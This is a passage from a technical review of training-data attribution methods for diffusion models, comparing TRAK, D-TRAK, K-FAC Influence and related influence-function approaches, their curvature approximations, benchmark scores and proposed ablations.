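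In a further experiment, the other methods average the query's gradient over 256 generated images that share the concept and vary in other ways, instead of explaining one image. D-TRAK then scores 1.00 on shapes, 1.00 on faces and 0.89 on AbC, and DAS scores 0.85, 1.00 and 0.895, compared with 0.95, 1.00 and 0.91 for Concept-TRAK. The training gradients still come from randomly noised images, so noise there can't be a serious obstacle on these benchmarks. However, averaging both reduces the noise in the query's gradient and changes the target from one image to what all the images have in common.

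Results for Stable Diffusion separate these two effects a little better. No ground truth is available, so a vision-language model judges whether each retrieved image contains the concept. For single images generated from prompts such as "a photo of a cat", Concept-TRAK's precision was 0.925 for cats and 0.480 on average over five species of cat. TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS found no cats. The prompt names only one concept, so difficulty separating cats from something else in the prompt can't explain the failure. After averaging over 256 images, D-TRAK and DAS reached 1.000 for cats and TRAK reached 0.900. This is consistent with noise or incidental details dominating the gradient of a single image.

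Averaging helps much less when all the images share two concepts. For prompts such as "cat in the style of graffiti art", D-TRAK and DAS, averaged over 256 images, both scored 0.925 for the style but 0.000 for the animal. TRAK scored 0.850 for the style and 0.125 for the animal, and Concept-TRAK scored 0.950 and 1.000. Averaging over more images cannot remove the graffiti style from the query's gradient if they all have it, but subtracting the prediction for a prompt without the animal can.

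## Influence functions that keep the full noise prediction

TRAK's derivation fails when the output function f is the training loss, because the loss is then linear in f. Classifiers can avoid this problem by using log-odds as f, but diffusion models have no log-odds, and the simple loss has become TRAK's standard output function for them.

### A linearised loss has no minimum

When an image is removed, the linearised loss on the remaining images keeps falling indefinitely in some direction, so there is no new minimum for the parameters to move to.

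Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ as the noise for both of its training images. If the added noise is 1 for the first image and 3 for the second, the total loss is (θ − 1)² + (θ − 3)², and training ends at θ = 2. The two gradients there are 2 and −2. The linearised losses are 1 + 2(θ − 2) and 1 − 2(θ − 2), which add up to 2 for every θ. Deleting the second image should move θ to 1, but the remaining linearised loss keeps falling as θ goes to minus infinity.

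A Newton step avoids this by dividing the leftover gradient by the curvature of the true loss, which is 2 per image, or 4 in total. TRAK with f = L instead divides by the Gram matrix of loss gradients, which here is 2² + (−2)² = 8. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for a model that fits its data more closely.

| Added noise | θ after retraining without the second image | Newton step with the true curvature | Step with the Gram matrix of loss gradients |
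|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.95 | −0.5 |

The Newton step covers half the distance because its curvature still includes the deleted image, an error that hardly matters with thousands of images. The error in the last column is more serious. Deleting an image should change little when the model fits closely, but the Gram matrix shrinks with the square of the model's errors, so the predicted change grows. The ranking would be unaffected if the predicted change grew by the same factor in every direction, but a real network fits some directions better than others, and the scores along those directions come out too large.

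Setting f = e^(−L) also leads to the same ranking. Then L = −log f, which is convex in f, and the classical formula with its second-derivative term gives the same result as TRAK with f = L and that term omitted, apart from a factor that depends only on the query. Using TRAK with the simple loss therefore amounts to assuming that e^(−L) is roughly linear in the parameters. In a classifier, e^(−L) is the probability of the correct class, which saturates near 0 and 1, and there is no obvious reason to expect e^(−L) to be closer to linear in a diffusion model.

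### Treating the whole prediction as the output

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, linearise less. They use the usual influence-function score, with the measured output on the query side and the simple loss on the training side, but replace its Hessian with a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. To build this matrix, they split the loss into an inner function, which they linearise, and an outer convex function, whose curvature they keep.

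The natural split for a diffusion model takes the noise prediction ε_θ as the inner function and the squared distance to the added noise as the outer one. A squared distance has the same curvature in every direction, so the matrix is

2 × the average of JᵀJ,

over training images, timesteps and draws of noise. All 3,072 entries of the prediction for a CIFAR image contribute to it.

The other split takes the whole loss as the inner function and the identity as the outer one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the resulting matrix as the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ, which is the Gram matrix of TRAK with f = L. But by their own definition this split should give zero, because the identity has no curvature. They are also wrong that the matrix equals the Hessian when the loss is linear in the parameters, since the Hessian of a linear function is zero and the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ usually isn't. The slip doesn't affect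 the experiments, and correcting it strengthens their case against this matrix.

The loss-based matrix contains less information about the network than JᵀJ does. If r is the prediction error ε_θ − ε, one noised image contributes 4Jᵀr rᵀJ to the loss-based matrix. In the earlier two-pixel example, r was (−0.1, −0.2), so this term weights the second pixel four times as heavily as the first and leaves out any change in the prediction at right angles to r. JᵀJ weights both pixels equally and includes changes in every direction.

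The average outer product of the loss gradients would equal JᵀJ, up to a constant, if the prediction errors were pure random noise of equal size in all entries. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this fact to estimate JᵀJ with little compute. They replace the real added noise with the model's own prediction plus fresh standard noise as the target, and average the outer products of the resulting gradients.

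The Gauss–Newton matrix drops part of the true Hessian, a sum of the network's second derivatives weighted by the errors r. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that this part becomes negligible when a model fits every training example almost perfectly. A diffusion model never does, because it cannot recover the added noise exactly. But the best possible denoiser's errors average to zero for any given noisy image, so the dropped part would too, though trained networks only approximate this.

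The added noise ε does not appear in the curvature matrix JᵀJ. D-TRAK's switch from the simple loss to the squared norm is equivalent to replacing ε with zeros, so it would leave this matrix unchanged. The switch would still change the gradients for the query and the training images. As in TRAK, these are gradients of scalars, so only the curvature uses the whole prediction.

### Making the matrix small enough to invert

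The CIFAR networks in these experiments have 38.3 million parameters, so the full matrix would have about 1.5 quadrillion entries. TRAK avoids a matrix of this size by randomly projecting the gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the full gradients and use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which ignores interactions between layers and compresses each layer's matrix.

The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the derivatives b of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and bbᵀ separately and combines the two averages, as if inputs and derivatives were independent. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 4.3 billion entries with two of 65,536 each, and the combination can be inverted by inverting the two small matrices. EK-FAC, a refinement, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures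 the curvature along each one. The main results use EK-FAC, although the method is called K-FAC Influence.

Convolutions apply the same weights at every position in an image, so K-FAC can handle the positions in two ways. The "expand" version treats each position as a separate case, while the "reduce" version first adds up the positions.

K-FAC Influence takes more compute than TRAK. On one A100 GPU, computing the curvature for CIFAR-10 took 35 hours, and computing the training gradients took nearly 6 more. TRAK needed about 15 hours for its training gradients and a minute to invert its matrix. K-FAC Influence also has to store a full-length gradient for each query, though rounding the entries to 8 bits left the ranking of the training images almost unchanged.

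### Predicting the simple loss

The main test measures the simple loss on 200 generated images per dataset. For CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the data. For ArtBench, they used 50 halves and the full set of 50,000 training paintings in ten styles. They trained the CIFAR networks for much longer than Zheng and colleagues had, because the earlier procedure stopped before the loss had converged at some timesteps.

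Each cell gives the LDS with the best damping and then, in brackets, with a default value close to zero.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 5.3% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| TRAK | 10.3% (1.3%) | 8.9% (5.2%) | 9.8% (7.5%) |
| D-TRAK | 20.9% (0.1%) | 15.4% (0.9%) | 13.8% (1.0%) |
| K-FAC Influence | 26.7% (26.2%) | 22.6% (20.4%) | 16.9% (16.0%) |
| One retrained model | 50.3% | 41.2% | 21.3% |

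K-FAC Influence and TRAK both use the gradient of the simple loss for the query and the training images, but K-FAC Influence scores about two and a half times as high on the two CIFAR datasets. It also beats D-TRAK in every comparison, by 3 to 7 points, with standard errors of about 1 point. Loss gradients can therefore predict the loss better than squared-norm gradients do when the curvature is treated differently. This is the best evidence so far for following the derivation.

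With longer training and different code, D-TRAK still scored about twice as high as TRAK on CIFAR-2. This gap is closer to the original result than to the small gap that Li and colleagues found. Mlodozeniec and colleagues never put the squared norm on the training side, so their results don't show that the simple loss is the best function to combine with K-FAC.

The last row of the table comes from retraining one extra network on each half and using its loss as the prediction. A noise-free prediction could score higher than this row, because a single network's loss includes its own run-to-run noise. If one network correlates at 0.50 with the average of five others, a rough calculation puts the limit for a noise-free prediction at about 0.85. The same calculation gives about 0.63 on ArtBench. K-FAC Influence scores far below both limits.

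### Damping

With default damping, K-FAC Influence loses at most about 2 points, while D-TRAK drops to 1% or less. The defaults put the older methods at a disadvantage. Park and colleagues had recommended no damping for TRAK, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the smallest numerically stable value, but a reader of the D-TRAK paper would not choose that value for D-TRAK. Still, most users cannot tune the damping on an LDS benchmark, so a method that works with any sufficiently small value is much easier to use.

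Without damping (scores in brackets), both older methods fail on CIFAR-2, as expected, because it has too few training images for a Gram matrix of full rank. CIFAR-10 and ArtBench have 50,000 training images each, which is enough for full rank. On these two datasets, TRAK keeps more than half of its score without damping, but D-TRAK still falls to about 1%. Damping must therefore do more for D-TRAK than make up for a Gram matrix that lacks full rank.

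TRAK's public code stores projected gradients as 16-bit numbers by default. That precision made the diffusion results much worse, so all the scores above use 32 bits.

### Which change made the difference

K-FAC Influence differs from TRAK in both the matrix it approximates and how it approximates it. To separate these differences, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used K-FAC to approximate both matrices on CIFAR-2. The matrix based on the noise prediction did only slightly better than the one based on the loss. "Expand" outperformed "reduce" more clearly, and EK-FAC improved on K-FAC in every configuration they tried.

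The small difference between the matrices is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. TRAK averages an image's gradient over all timesteps and draws of noise before taking the outer product. If two draws give gradients of 3 and −3 for a parameter, they average to 0 and the image adds no curvature for that parameter, whereas taking the products first gives 9. The "expand" version takes the products first whichever matrix it approximates, so it already fixes much of what is wrong with TRAK's matrix. The "reduce" version of the loss-based matrix averages first, as TRAK does, and it performed worst of all. The order of averaging may therefore matter more than whether the errors are real or simulated. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from avoiding random projection.

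Hong and colleagues tested whether better curvature approximations give better attribution, using small classifiers trained on about 1,600 images of handwritten digits. More accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's wrong estimates of the curvature along each direction, which EK-FAC corrects. However, in TRAK's ablation on cats and dogs, Park and colleagues found that restoring the missing second-derivative term lowered the score, so a single correction can do harm when the other approximations stay in place.

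Later methods do not all keep the whole prediction. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* aims to estimate the squared shift in the full prediction, like the Diffusion Attribution Score, and uses K-FAC, but it sums the entries of the prediction before differentiating. If two pixels have Jacobian rows j₁ and j₂, its curvature comes from (j₁ + j₂)(j₁ + j₂)ᵀ instead of j₁j₁ᵀ + j₂j₂ᵀ. If the rows were exact opposites, the first expression would be zero even though both pixels respond to the parameters. The method still outperformed the best unlearning-based methods on two of three datasets in retraining tests. It also drops the training-side residual, which had a negligible effect on the ranking in its ablations. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the parameter Hessian by computing how training images affect the score function,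 which is the noise prediction up to scale, without going through the network's weights.

### Removal and the sign of the effect

For the removal test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues took five generated images, removed the training images with the highest scores for each, and retrained. The table shows how much the simple loss on the generated image rose.

| Removed | Random | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC Influence |
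|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, 2% | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| CIFAR-2, 10% | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.0037 | 0.0044 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 0.00026 | 0.00055 | 0.00079 | 0.00067 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.00031 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

They conclude that K-FAC Influence consistently picks more influential images. The results support this in the comparison with TRAK, but hardly in the one with D-TRAK, which does as well or slightly better on CIFAR-10. With only five images, the standard errors of 0.0003 to 0.0006 are as large as most of the differences.

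In the random column, removing 10% of the CIFAR-2 training images raised the loss barely more than removing 2%, so most of the increase must come from retraining rather than from the missing images. Retraining likely raises the loss in part because the original model generated the images used to measure it, and denoises them better than another model would.

Similarly, when half the training data is removed, the loss on a generated image nearly always rises, whichever half it is, because the network has less data to learn from. Influence functions instead predict rises and falls about equally often. This is unavoidable because the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so the scores for any query also sum to zero, whatever matrix stands between the gradients. If the formula predicts that removing one half raises the loss by 0.002, it must predict that removing the other half lowers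 it by 0.002.

LDS does not penalise this error, because it compares only subsets of the same size and is unaffected by a rise that they all share. The formula also overestimates the size of the changes. Its scores can help find important images, but they are not estimates of how much worse the model would get without those images.

### Which quantities the scores can predict

The simple loss is convenient to predict, but it is more natural to ask how the training data affected the probability of generating the image. Someone with a copyright claim might ask, for example, whether the model would have been much less likely to produce an image if certain works had been left out of its training data. The output to measure would then be log p_θ(x), the log-probability of the image under the model. For a diffusion model, this takes a lot of computation and is awkward to differentiate, so Mlodozeniec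 and colleagues considered three substitutes.

- The simple loss.
- The variational bound, which has the clearest mathematical link to the log-probability.
- The probability of the particular sequence of noisy images that led to the picture. Many other sequences end in the same picture, and rescaling the noisy images changes this number without changing what the model generates.

They then measured the variational bound on the retrained networks and tried to predict it. The two K-FAC rows use the same curvature and training gradients and differ only in the query's feature function.

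| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| TRAK | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| K-FAC Influence with the bound's gradient | 13.6% | 10.4% |
| D-TRAK | 18.5% | 10.5% |
| K-FAC Influence with the simple loss's gradient | 27.1% | 15.4% |
| One retrained model | 43.7% | 16.4% |

The gradient of the simple loss predicts the bound better than the bound's own gradient, which is the correct one for the task. On CIFAR-2 it does better by a factor of two, and the correct gradient also does worse than D-TRAK. Zheng and colleagues had also seen the simple loss beat the bound, but they changed the training side and the Gram matrix together with the query. Here the training side and the Gram matrix stay fixed, so a badly chosen curvature matrix cannot fully explain why mismatched functions work.

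To test predictions of the log-probability itself, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-2 with small random amounts added to the pixel values, because without them the images have no probability density. They computed the density with a deterministic form of the sampler, which gives slightly different probabilities from the random sampler that made the pictures. K-FAC Influence predicted changes in the log-probability reasonably well, and the simple loss again worked better than the bound as a feature function.

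### Noisier timesteps make better predictors

The bound gives far more weight to the low-noise single-timestep losses L_t than the simple loss does, so sampling could explain part of its problem. With 250 random timesteps out of 1,000, any given timestep is missing from 78% of the gradient estimates, which makes the estimates worse when a few timesteps have much of the weight.

This cannot explain the results for individual timesteps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured L_t on retrained CIFAR-2 networks and tried to predict it with the gradient of the loss at each of the other timesteps. Gradients from noisier timesteps generally predicted the losses at cleaner timesteps well, and sometimes significantly better than the gradients from those cleaner timesteps did. Gradients from timesteps between about 200 and 500 predicted the losses at many other timesteps well.

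If the linear approximation caused the mismatch, a smaller change to the training data should reduce it. They tested this by halving the weight of the chosen images in the training loss instead of removing them. The correct gradient then failed completely for timesteps up to 200. Gradients from noisier timesteps still correlated more strongly with the loss at cleaner ones, but now negatively.

In this experiment, the retrained networks' measured losses at different timesteps were also negatively correlated, so a network that improved at one noise level tended to get worse at another. Perhaps the method can predict the loss at middle timesteps, and predicts the losses at other timesteps only to the extent that they correlate with it, positively or negatively. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.4 with the loss at timestep 300, and that loss correlates at 0.8 with the loss at timestep 50. The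 scores for timestep 300 should then correlate at about 0.32 with the loss at timestep 50, which is better than the correct scores if those reach only 0.15. This would explain the change of sign, but not why the correct gradient does so badly at clean timesteps.

### Quantities that hardly depend on the data

A measured output can also be hard to predict because it barely changes. For a given generated image, the variational bound was almost the same whichever half of the data the network was trained on. If one image had a higher bound than another under one network, it nearly always did under the other networks too.

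The log-probability behaved in the same way, which suggests that the cause isn't the bound being a poor stand-in for it. Once the training sets are large enough, networks trained on entirely separate sets generate nearly identical pictures from the same random seed. Their log-probabilities, bounds and simple losses for a given picture are also nearly equal. The bound seems to need less data than the simple loss to become nearly equal across networks. This may be why one retrained network predicts the others' simple loss on CIFAR-10 fairly well (41.2%) but their bound poorly (16.4%).

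In the copyright question, then, removing the works might hardly change the probability of the picture. A high LDS would not contradict this, since LDS depends only on the order of the retrained networks, not on how far apart they are.

The comparison with one retrained network could also show why no feature function predicted the squared norm in the D-TRAK experiments. It needs no new training, because Zheng and colleagues already trained three networks on each subset. If the squared norms of networks trained on the same subset don't correlate across subsets, the choice of data has no detectable effect on the norm. If they do correlate, the data affects the norm and the attribution methods failed to predict that effect.

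## Why a mismatched output function can still work

To explain D-TRAK's success, Zheng and colleagues point to a similar puzzle in adversarial attacks, where an attacker slightly alters an image to make a classifier fail. Following the gradient of the loss often works badly there, and using another function of the network's outputs works better. The parallel is loose, because an attack can stall when a confident classifier has almost no loss gradient, whereas TRAK's Gram matrix cancels any factor that all gradients share.

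Four explanations seem worth testing. Each makes a different prediction about the gap between the squared norm and the simple loss.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Less noise: gradients of the simple loss need more averaging | The gap closes as timesteps and draws of noise increase |
| Better curvature: the squared norm yields a better Gram matrix | The gap disappears if both functions use the same good matrix |
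| Shared features: most functions of the noise prediction carry much the same information | Functions that use many rows of the Jacobian J do well, and functions that use few do badly |
| Tuning: the experiments happened to suit the squared norm | The gap disappears at each function's best checkpoint and damping |

More than one of them could be true.

### Less noise

For one noised image, the gradient of the simple loss is 2rᵀJ, where r = ε_θ − ε is the prediction error. In a well-trained network, r consists mostly of noise that no network could have predicted, so it changes from draw to draw. A gradient computed from a few draws is therefore unreliable, and computing it from more timesteps should help.

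Using more timesteps narrows the gap in LDS between the simple loss and the squared norm, but doesn't close it. On held-out CIFAR-2 images, the gap was 14.1 points with 10 timesteps, 11.3 with 100 and 10.0 with 1,000. On generated images, it was 11.1, 10.6 and 8.5. If each function's remaining shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of timesteps, unlimited timesteps would bring the simple loss to about 22.7% on held-out images and the squared norm to about 32.5%, a gap of about 10 points. If the shortfall is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the number of timesteps, the gap would still be about 9 points. So if this extrapolation is right, noise can account for roughly a third of the gap at 10 timesteps.

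The average of the noise prediction gives this explanation some further support. Its row weights are constant, so they add no randomness. With 10 timesteps, it narrowly had the highest LDS of all seven functions (24.91%), but three others beat it with 100 and 1,000.

Random weights alone can't be the problem, though. The squared norm weights the rows of J by ε_θ, which follows the added noise closely and is nearly as random. What matters is how much of the gradient survives averaging. For Gaussian noise, a standard result called Stein's identity gives

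average of εᵀJ = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇(average of div ε_θ),

where div ε_θ adds up how strongly each entry of the noise prediction responds to the same entry of the noisy image. This average is usually not zero, because the network sees an image that contains the noise. The gradient of the simple loss is twice the difference between ε_θᵀJ and εᵀJ, and in a well-trained network the two averages may nearly cancel.

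Suppose the averages for two parameters are (10, 4) and (9.8, 4.3). Their difference, (0.2, −0.3), is about 30 times shorter than the first vector. If r is a fifth as long as ε, the random error in the difference is only about 5 times smaller. The simple loss's signal-to-noise ratio is then about a sixth of the squared norm's, so it needs about 36 times as many draws for the same relative accuracy. These numbers are invented, but anyone with access to the gradients could measure the real ones without retraining a model.

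The size of r matters less than one might think. It tends to be largest at the cleanest timesteps, so if small errors were the problem, the simple loss should do relatively well there. Instead, the gap on generated images was wider when Zheng and colleagues took all 100 gradients from the first 100 timesteps (16.2 points) than when they used evenly spaced timesteps (9.9 points).

### Better curvature

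The squared norm might also help by changing the Gram matrix. Let u be a random vector whose entries have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. If u is independent of J, then

average of JᵀuuᵀJ = JᵀJ.

With two rows, for example, u = (1, 1) gives (j₁ + j₂)(j₁ + j₂)ᵀ and u = (1, −1) gives (j₁ − j₂)(j₁ − j₂)ᵀ. Averaging the two cancels the cross terms and leaves j₁j₁ᵀ + j₂j₂ᵀ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues rely on this cancellation when they estimate curvature from randomly sampled targets.

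D-TRAK's row weights, ε_θ, look a little like such a vector u, so its Gram matrix may be closer to JᵀJ than TRAK's is. This is a conjecture that Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not make, and they describe D-TRAK's changes as lacking any theoretical motivation.

The 1-norm fits the conjecture because its weights are the signs of the entries, which have unit variance if positive and negative signs are equally common. The end of the interpolation that uses the added noise itself also fits, because the noise entries have exactly the right covariance. The average did almost as well as the squared norm, even though it fits the conjecture badly. It gives every row the same weight, so its Gram matrix misses any parameter change that raises some pixels of the prediction and lowers others by the same amount.

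The assumptions also fail in several ways:

- The noise prediction and J both depend on the noisy image, so they are not independent. If they were, and each image had its own noise, the inner product between two images' gradients would average to zero and D-TRAK could predict nothing.
- At clean timesteps, the network can't recover much of the noise, so ε_θ has less than unit variance in some directions.
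- Each image contributes one averaged gradient to the matrix. With 5,000 images, the matrix has at most 5,000 independent directions, whereas JᵀJ can have many more.

D-TRAK's need for damping is another reason to doubt that its matrix is a good estimate of JᵀJ. A good curvature matrix should need little damping, as is the case for K-FAC Influence, but D-TRAK fails without it even on CIFAR-10. The cause could be sampling error, since the matrix uses one gradient per image, but that would also make it a poor estimate of JᵀJ.

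Whether or not the squared norm improves the matrix, a bad matrix seems to hurt the simple loss. K-FAC Influence keeps the gradients of the simple loss and beats D-TRAK. The direct comparison of the two matrices showed only a small difference, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues did not tune the damping for every variant or measure how closely each one approximated the true curvature, so the comparison may understate or overstate the effect.

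Curvature is also the only one of the four explanations that applies much to other kinds of model. Classifiers and language models have no added noise to average over, but the loss still seems to work less well as an output function the more closely they fit their training data. This pattern is suggestive, but the comparisons behind it also differ in many other ways.

The simple loss might be failing only because some training images have much longer gradients than others. Zheng and colleagues tested two methods that correct for length after applying the Gram matrix. One divides each score by the length of the training image's gradient, and the other by that gradient's length after multiplication by the inverse matrix. With 100 timesteps on held-out CIFAR-2 images, the methods reached 21.46% and 23.43%, compared with 23.59% for ordinary TRAK. Correcting the final scores is therefore not enough.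 But both methods leave the matrix itself unchanged, so images with long gradients can still dominate it.

### Shared features

Every function in these experiments has a gradient of the form vᵀJ. A parameter that affects one pixel of the noise prediction usually affects many others, so two training images that change the network in similar ways may have similar gradients under many choices of v.

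This would explain why such different functions give similar results. With 1,000 timesteps, the squared norm, the 2-norm and the 1-norm were within a tenth of a point of each other. It would also explain why the maximum norm, which uses only one row of J at each timestep, does worse. If the largest entry is in the sky for one image and in a car's wheel for another, the two gradients describe different parts of the output and may have little in common, even when the images are alike. More timesteps helped, but even 1,000 timesteps cover at most 1,000 of the 3,072 rows, each at a different noise level.

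Shared features explain the maximum norm's poor performance better than the curvature conjecture does. If the maximum norm selected rows at random, the average of their outer products would be proportional to JᵀJ, so its Gram matrix would be correct on average. The poor performance more likely comes from comparing unrelated rows.

However, shared features don't explain why the simple loss does worse than the squared norm. The prediction error r is also spread over all 3,072 entries, so rᵀJ mixes every row of J. Something else must make r a worse set of weights than ε_θ, which leaves the earlier explanations, noise or curvature.

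### Tuning

Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that D-TRAK's changes were "directly optimised for improvements in LDS scores". Zheng and colleagues chose the squared norm after comparing seven functions on CIFAR-2, so its advantage there could in principle have been luck. But they kept the same function for CelebA and ArtBench, and luck on CIFAR-2 can't explain why it also beat the simple loss on those datasets.

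Choosing the best of 27 values of the damping parameter λ on the same benchmark inflates a score slightly. This could hardly produce a gap of 10 points, because most of these scores have standard deviations of about half a point and both methods had the same advantage.

A better checkpoint and more averaging could explain most of the gap for the model fine-tuned on ArtBench-2, but they can't explain the gap on CIFAR-2. There, the squared norm stayed ahead in every ablation and kept a large lead when Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned the damping for both methods.

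### What theory says about TRAK's errors

Tong and colleagues' theory of how large TRAK's errors are requires strong assumptions. They assume that the training examples are drawn independently and that the labels come from a model of the same form as the one being trained, with true parameters β*. They also assume that there are more examples than parameters, that the data determine every direction in parameter space reasonably well, and that the loss is strongly convex in the output f, meaning that its second derivative never falls below a fixed positive number.

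The paper shows that linear models and networks with one hidden layer can meet the conditions on the model, but a diffusion network with 35.7 million parameters trained on 5,000 images clearly does not. Convexity is doubtful even for a classifier that fits its data closely, since the second derivative is p(1 − p), or about 0.001 at p = 0.999. For models with more parameters than training examples, the paper only outlines a version of the result that adds a penalty on large parameters.

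The theory considers two extreme cases, one where the query is itself a training example and one where it is unrelated to all of them. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the true influence is ‖β*‖²/n in the first case and ‖β*‖/n in the second, where n is the number of training examples. Since ‖β*‖ is large under the theory's scaling, the influence is much larger in the first case.

The leave-one-out step adds an error smaller than the influence by a factor of about √n. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 1% of the influence, up to constants. Linearisation adds a much larger error, but strong influences remain separated from weak ones. In the three-class simulation with 200 parameters, it raised the 95th percentile of both strong and weak influences by about 80%. Errors like this make the scores useless for estimating how much an output would change, but have little effect on a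 search for the most influential examples.

Projection can do more damage. The next table shows the 5th percentile of strong influences divided by the 95th percentile of weak ones. A value below 1 means the two groups overlap.

| Projected dimensions, as a share of the parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|
| No projection | 1.49 |
| 75% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.42 |

To keep the groups apart, the projection dimension k has to be much larger than d/‖β*‖², where d is the number of parameters. When scores are averaged over M independent models, only the product Mk has to be that large. But TRAK averages the training-side weights separately from the rest of the formula. Tong and colleagues show that this leaves an error equal to the covariance between the two parts, and adding models does not remove it. Separate averaging still raised TRAK's LDS in the ablation by Park and colleagues,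 so this is another case where the less faithful version predicted better.

None of these theorems covers a mismatched output function, because in all of them the same f defines the influence, supplies every gradient and determines the loss. They also concern the full classical formula, including the second-derivative term that TRAK omits, and their convexity assumption fails if f is the loss.

Projection does not seem to explain the gap between the two functions in diffusion models either. When Zheng and colleagues raised k from 4,096 to 32,768, with 100 timesteps, the LDS on held-out CIFAR-2 images rose by 4.1 points for the simple loss and 2.9 points for the squared norm, so the gap hardly changed.

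Part of the argument may carry over informally. If the query is identical to a training image and both get the same noise, their gradients are identical under any function. The score φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ is then positive and usually large. For an unrelated image, the score should be small no matter which function we differentiate. A mismatched function could therefore separate related images from unrelated ones without correctly estimating the effect of removing them.

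### Does TRAK simulate retraining?

Park and colleagues derive TRAK as an approximation to retraining. They also note that approximating the curvature in influence functions with a Gauss–Newton matrix gives the same single-model formula. Under this interpretation, TRAK works because it estimates how the parameters would move if an example were missing. TRAK can also be interpreted as measuring how similar two gradients are, after discounting directions that many training examples share. Training on one example tends to improve the model's output on similar examples, so this measure would predict the effects of retraining without simulating it.

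In ordinary linear regression, the readings differ by little more than one factor. Deleting training example i changes the prediction for a query x by

−xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where X contains the training inputs, eᵢ is the model's error on example i, and hᵢ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the fit depends on it. The part before the dot is the corrected similarity, with a minus sign because the example is being removed. The rest is the error that the model would make on example i if it had never seen it.

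D-TRAK is better explained as measuring similarity between images than as simulating retraining. Its scores barely predict the squared norm of retrained models' noise predictions, though they should if they simulated how retraining changes that norm. They do predict the simple loss, which is expected if training on an image lowers the loss on similar images.

Results from partly trained models also support this explanation. The retraining derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores for CIFAR-10 from models whose training stopped early. The LDS was 0.100 after 1 epoch, 0.204 after 5, 0.265 after 10 and 0.308 after 25. The 5-epoch score was about two-thirds of the 25-epoch score, although models trained for 5 epochs are presumably still some way from a minimum. Gradients can be used to identify similar images well before training ends.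 This evidence is only moderate, since an approximate simulation of retraining might also degrade gradually as models get further from a minimum.

Some evidence counts against explaining these methods as measures of similarity alone. For classifiers, TRAK does worse without its training-side weights, which come from the model's error on each training example, not from the example's similarity to the query. K-FAC Influence is even harder to explain by similarity alone, because it follows the derivation more closely than TRAK does and predicts the loss better than D-TRAK.

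TRAK's scores also partly agree with datamodels, which come from actual retraining. Among the training examples that are relevant according to a datamodel, the rank correlation with datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.19 with 20. It was zero for TracIn and 0.03 for influence functions. This fits both readings, because TracIn has no correction for shared directions.

The regression formula may explain why a mismatched output function can still work. When a model fits example i almost perfectly, its error eᵢ is close to 0 and its leverage hᵢ is close to 1, but eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) need not be small. If eᵢ = 0.01 and hᵢ = 0.99, the error on example i after training without it would be 1. TRAK keeps eᵢ but drops the denominator, so it can badly understate the influence of examples the model has memorised. A weight that does not vanish as the model fits its data, such as the noise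 prediction in D-TRAK, could therefore predict the effects of retraining better than the error does.

This might also be why Khaddaj and colleagues lost nothing by dropping the training-side weights for very confident models. Restoring the denominator made no difference in the classifier ablation, but that test could hardly have shown an effect, because the average leverage over 10,000 training images is at most 0.2 after projection to 2,000 dimensions. The idea has not been tested on deep networks.

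Similarity therefore seems to better explain why a mismatched function works at all, while the retraining derivation seems more useful for improving on it. A user who only wants a list of influential images may not need to choose between them. The choice matters for someone who wants to know how much an output would change, because similarity doesn't measure that.

### Changing one part at a time

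D-TRAK replaces the output function in the query's gradient, the training gradients and the Gram matrix all at once. An experiment could replace it in each one separately.

| Part of the formula | Choices |
|---|---|
| Query gradient | Simple loss, squared norm |
| Training gradients | Simple loss, squared norm |
| Matrix to invert | Built from simple-loss gradients, squared-norm gradients or randomly sampled targets, or no reweighting |

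This gives 16 combinations. The measured output would be the simple loss for all of them, computed on the networks already retrained for the CIFAR-2 benchmark (three on each of 64 subsets), so the experiment would need no further retraining. Each draw of noise requires three gradient computations, with row weights ε, ε_θ and a fresh random vector u. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives the gradient of the simple loss. All combinations should use the same noise and the same projection matrix, since gradients projected with different matrices are not comparable.

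Damping needs the most care. The gradients differ in length, so one should first rescale the matrices to have the same average eigenvalue. One could then choose λ separately for each combination using half of the query images and report the LDS on the other half. Repeating the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 timesteps, and at an early and a final checkpoint, would also test the effects of noise and tuning.

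| Possible result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| With simple-loss gradients on both sides, the squared-norm matrix raises the LDS | Better curvature |
| With the same matrix, squared-norm gradients win at 10 timesteps but not at 1,000 | Less noise |
| The squared norm does well on both sides but badly on only one | Gradient similarity |
| Simple-loss gradients with the sampled-target matrix do best once there are enough timesteps | Simulated retraining |

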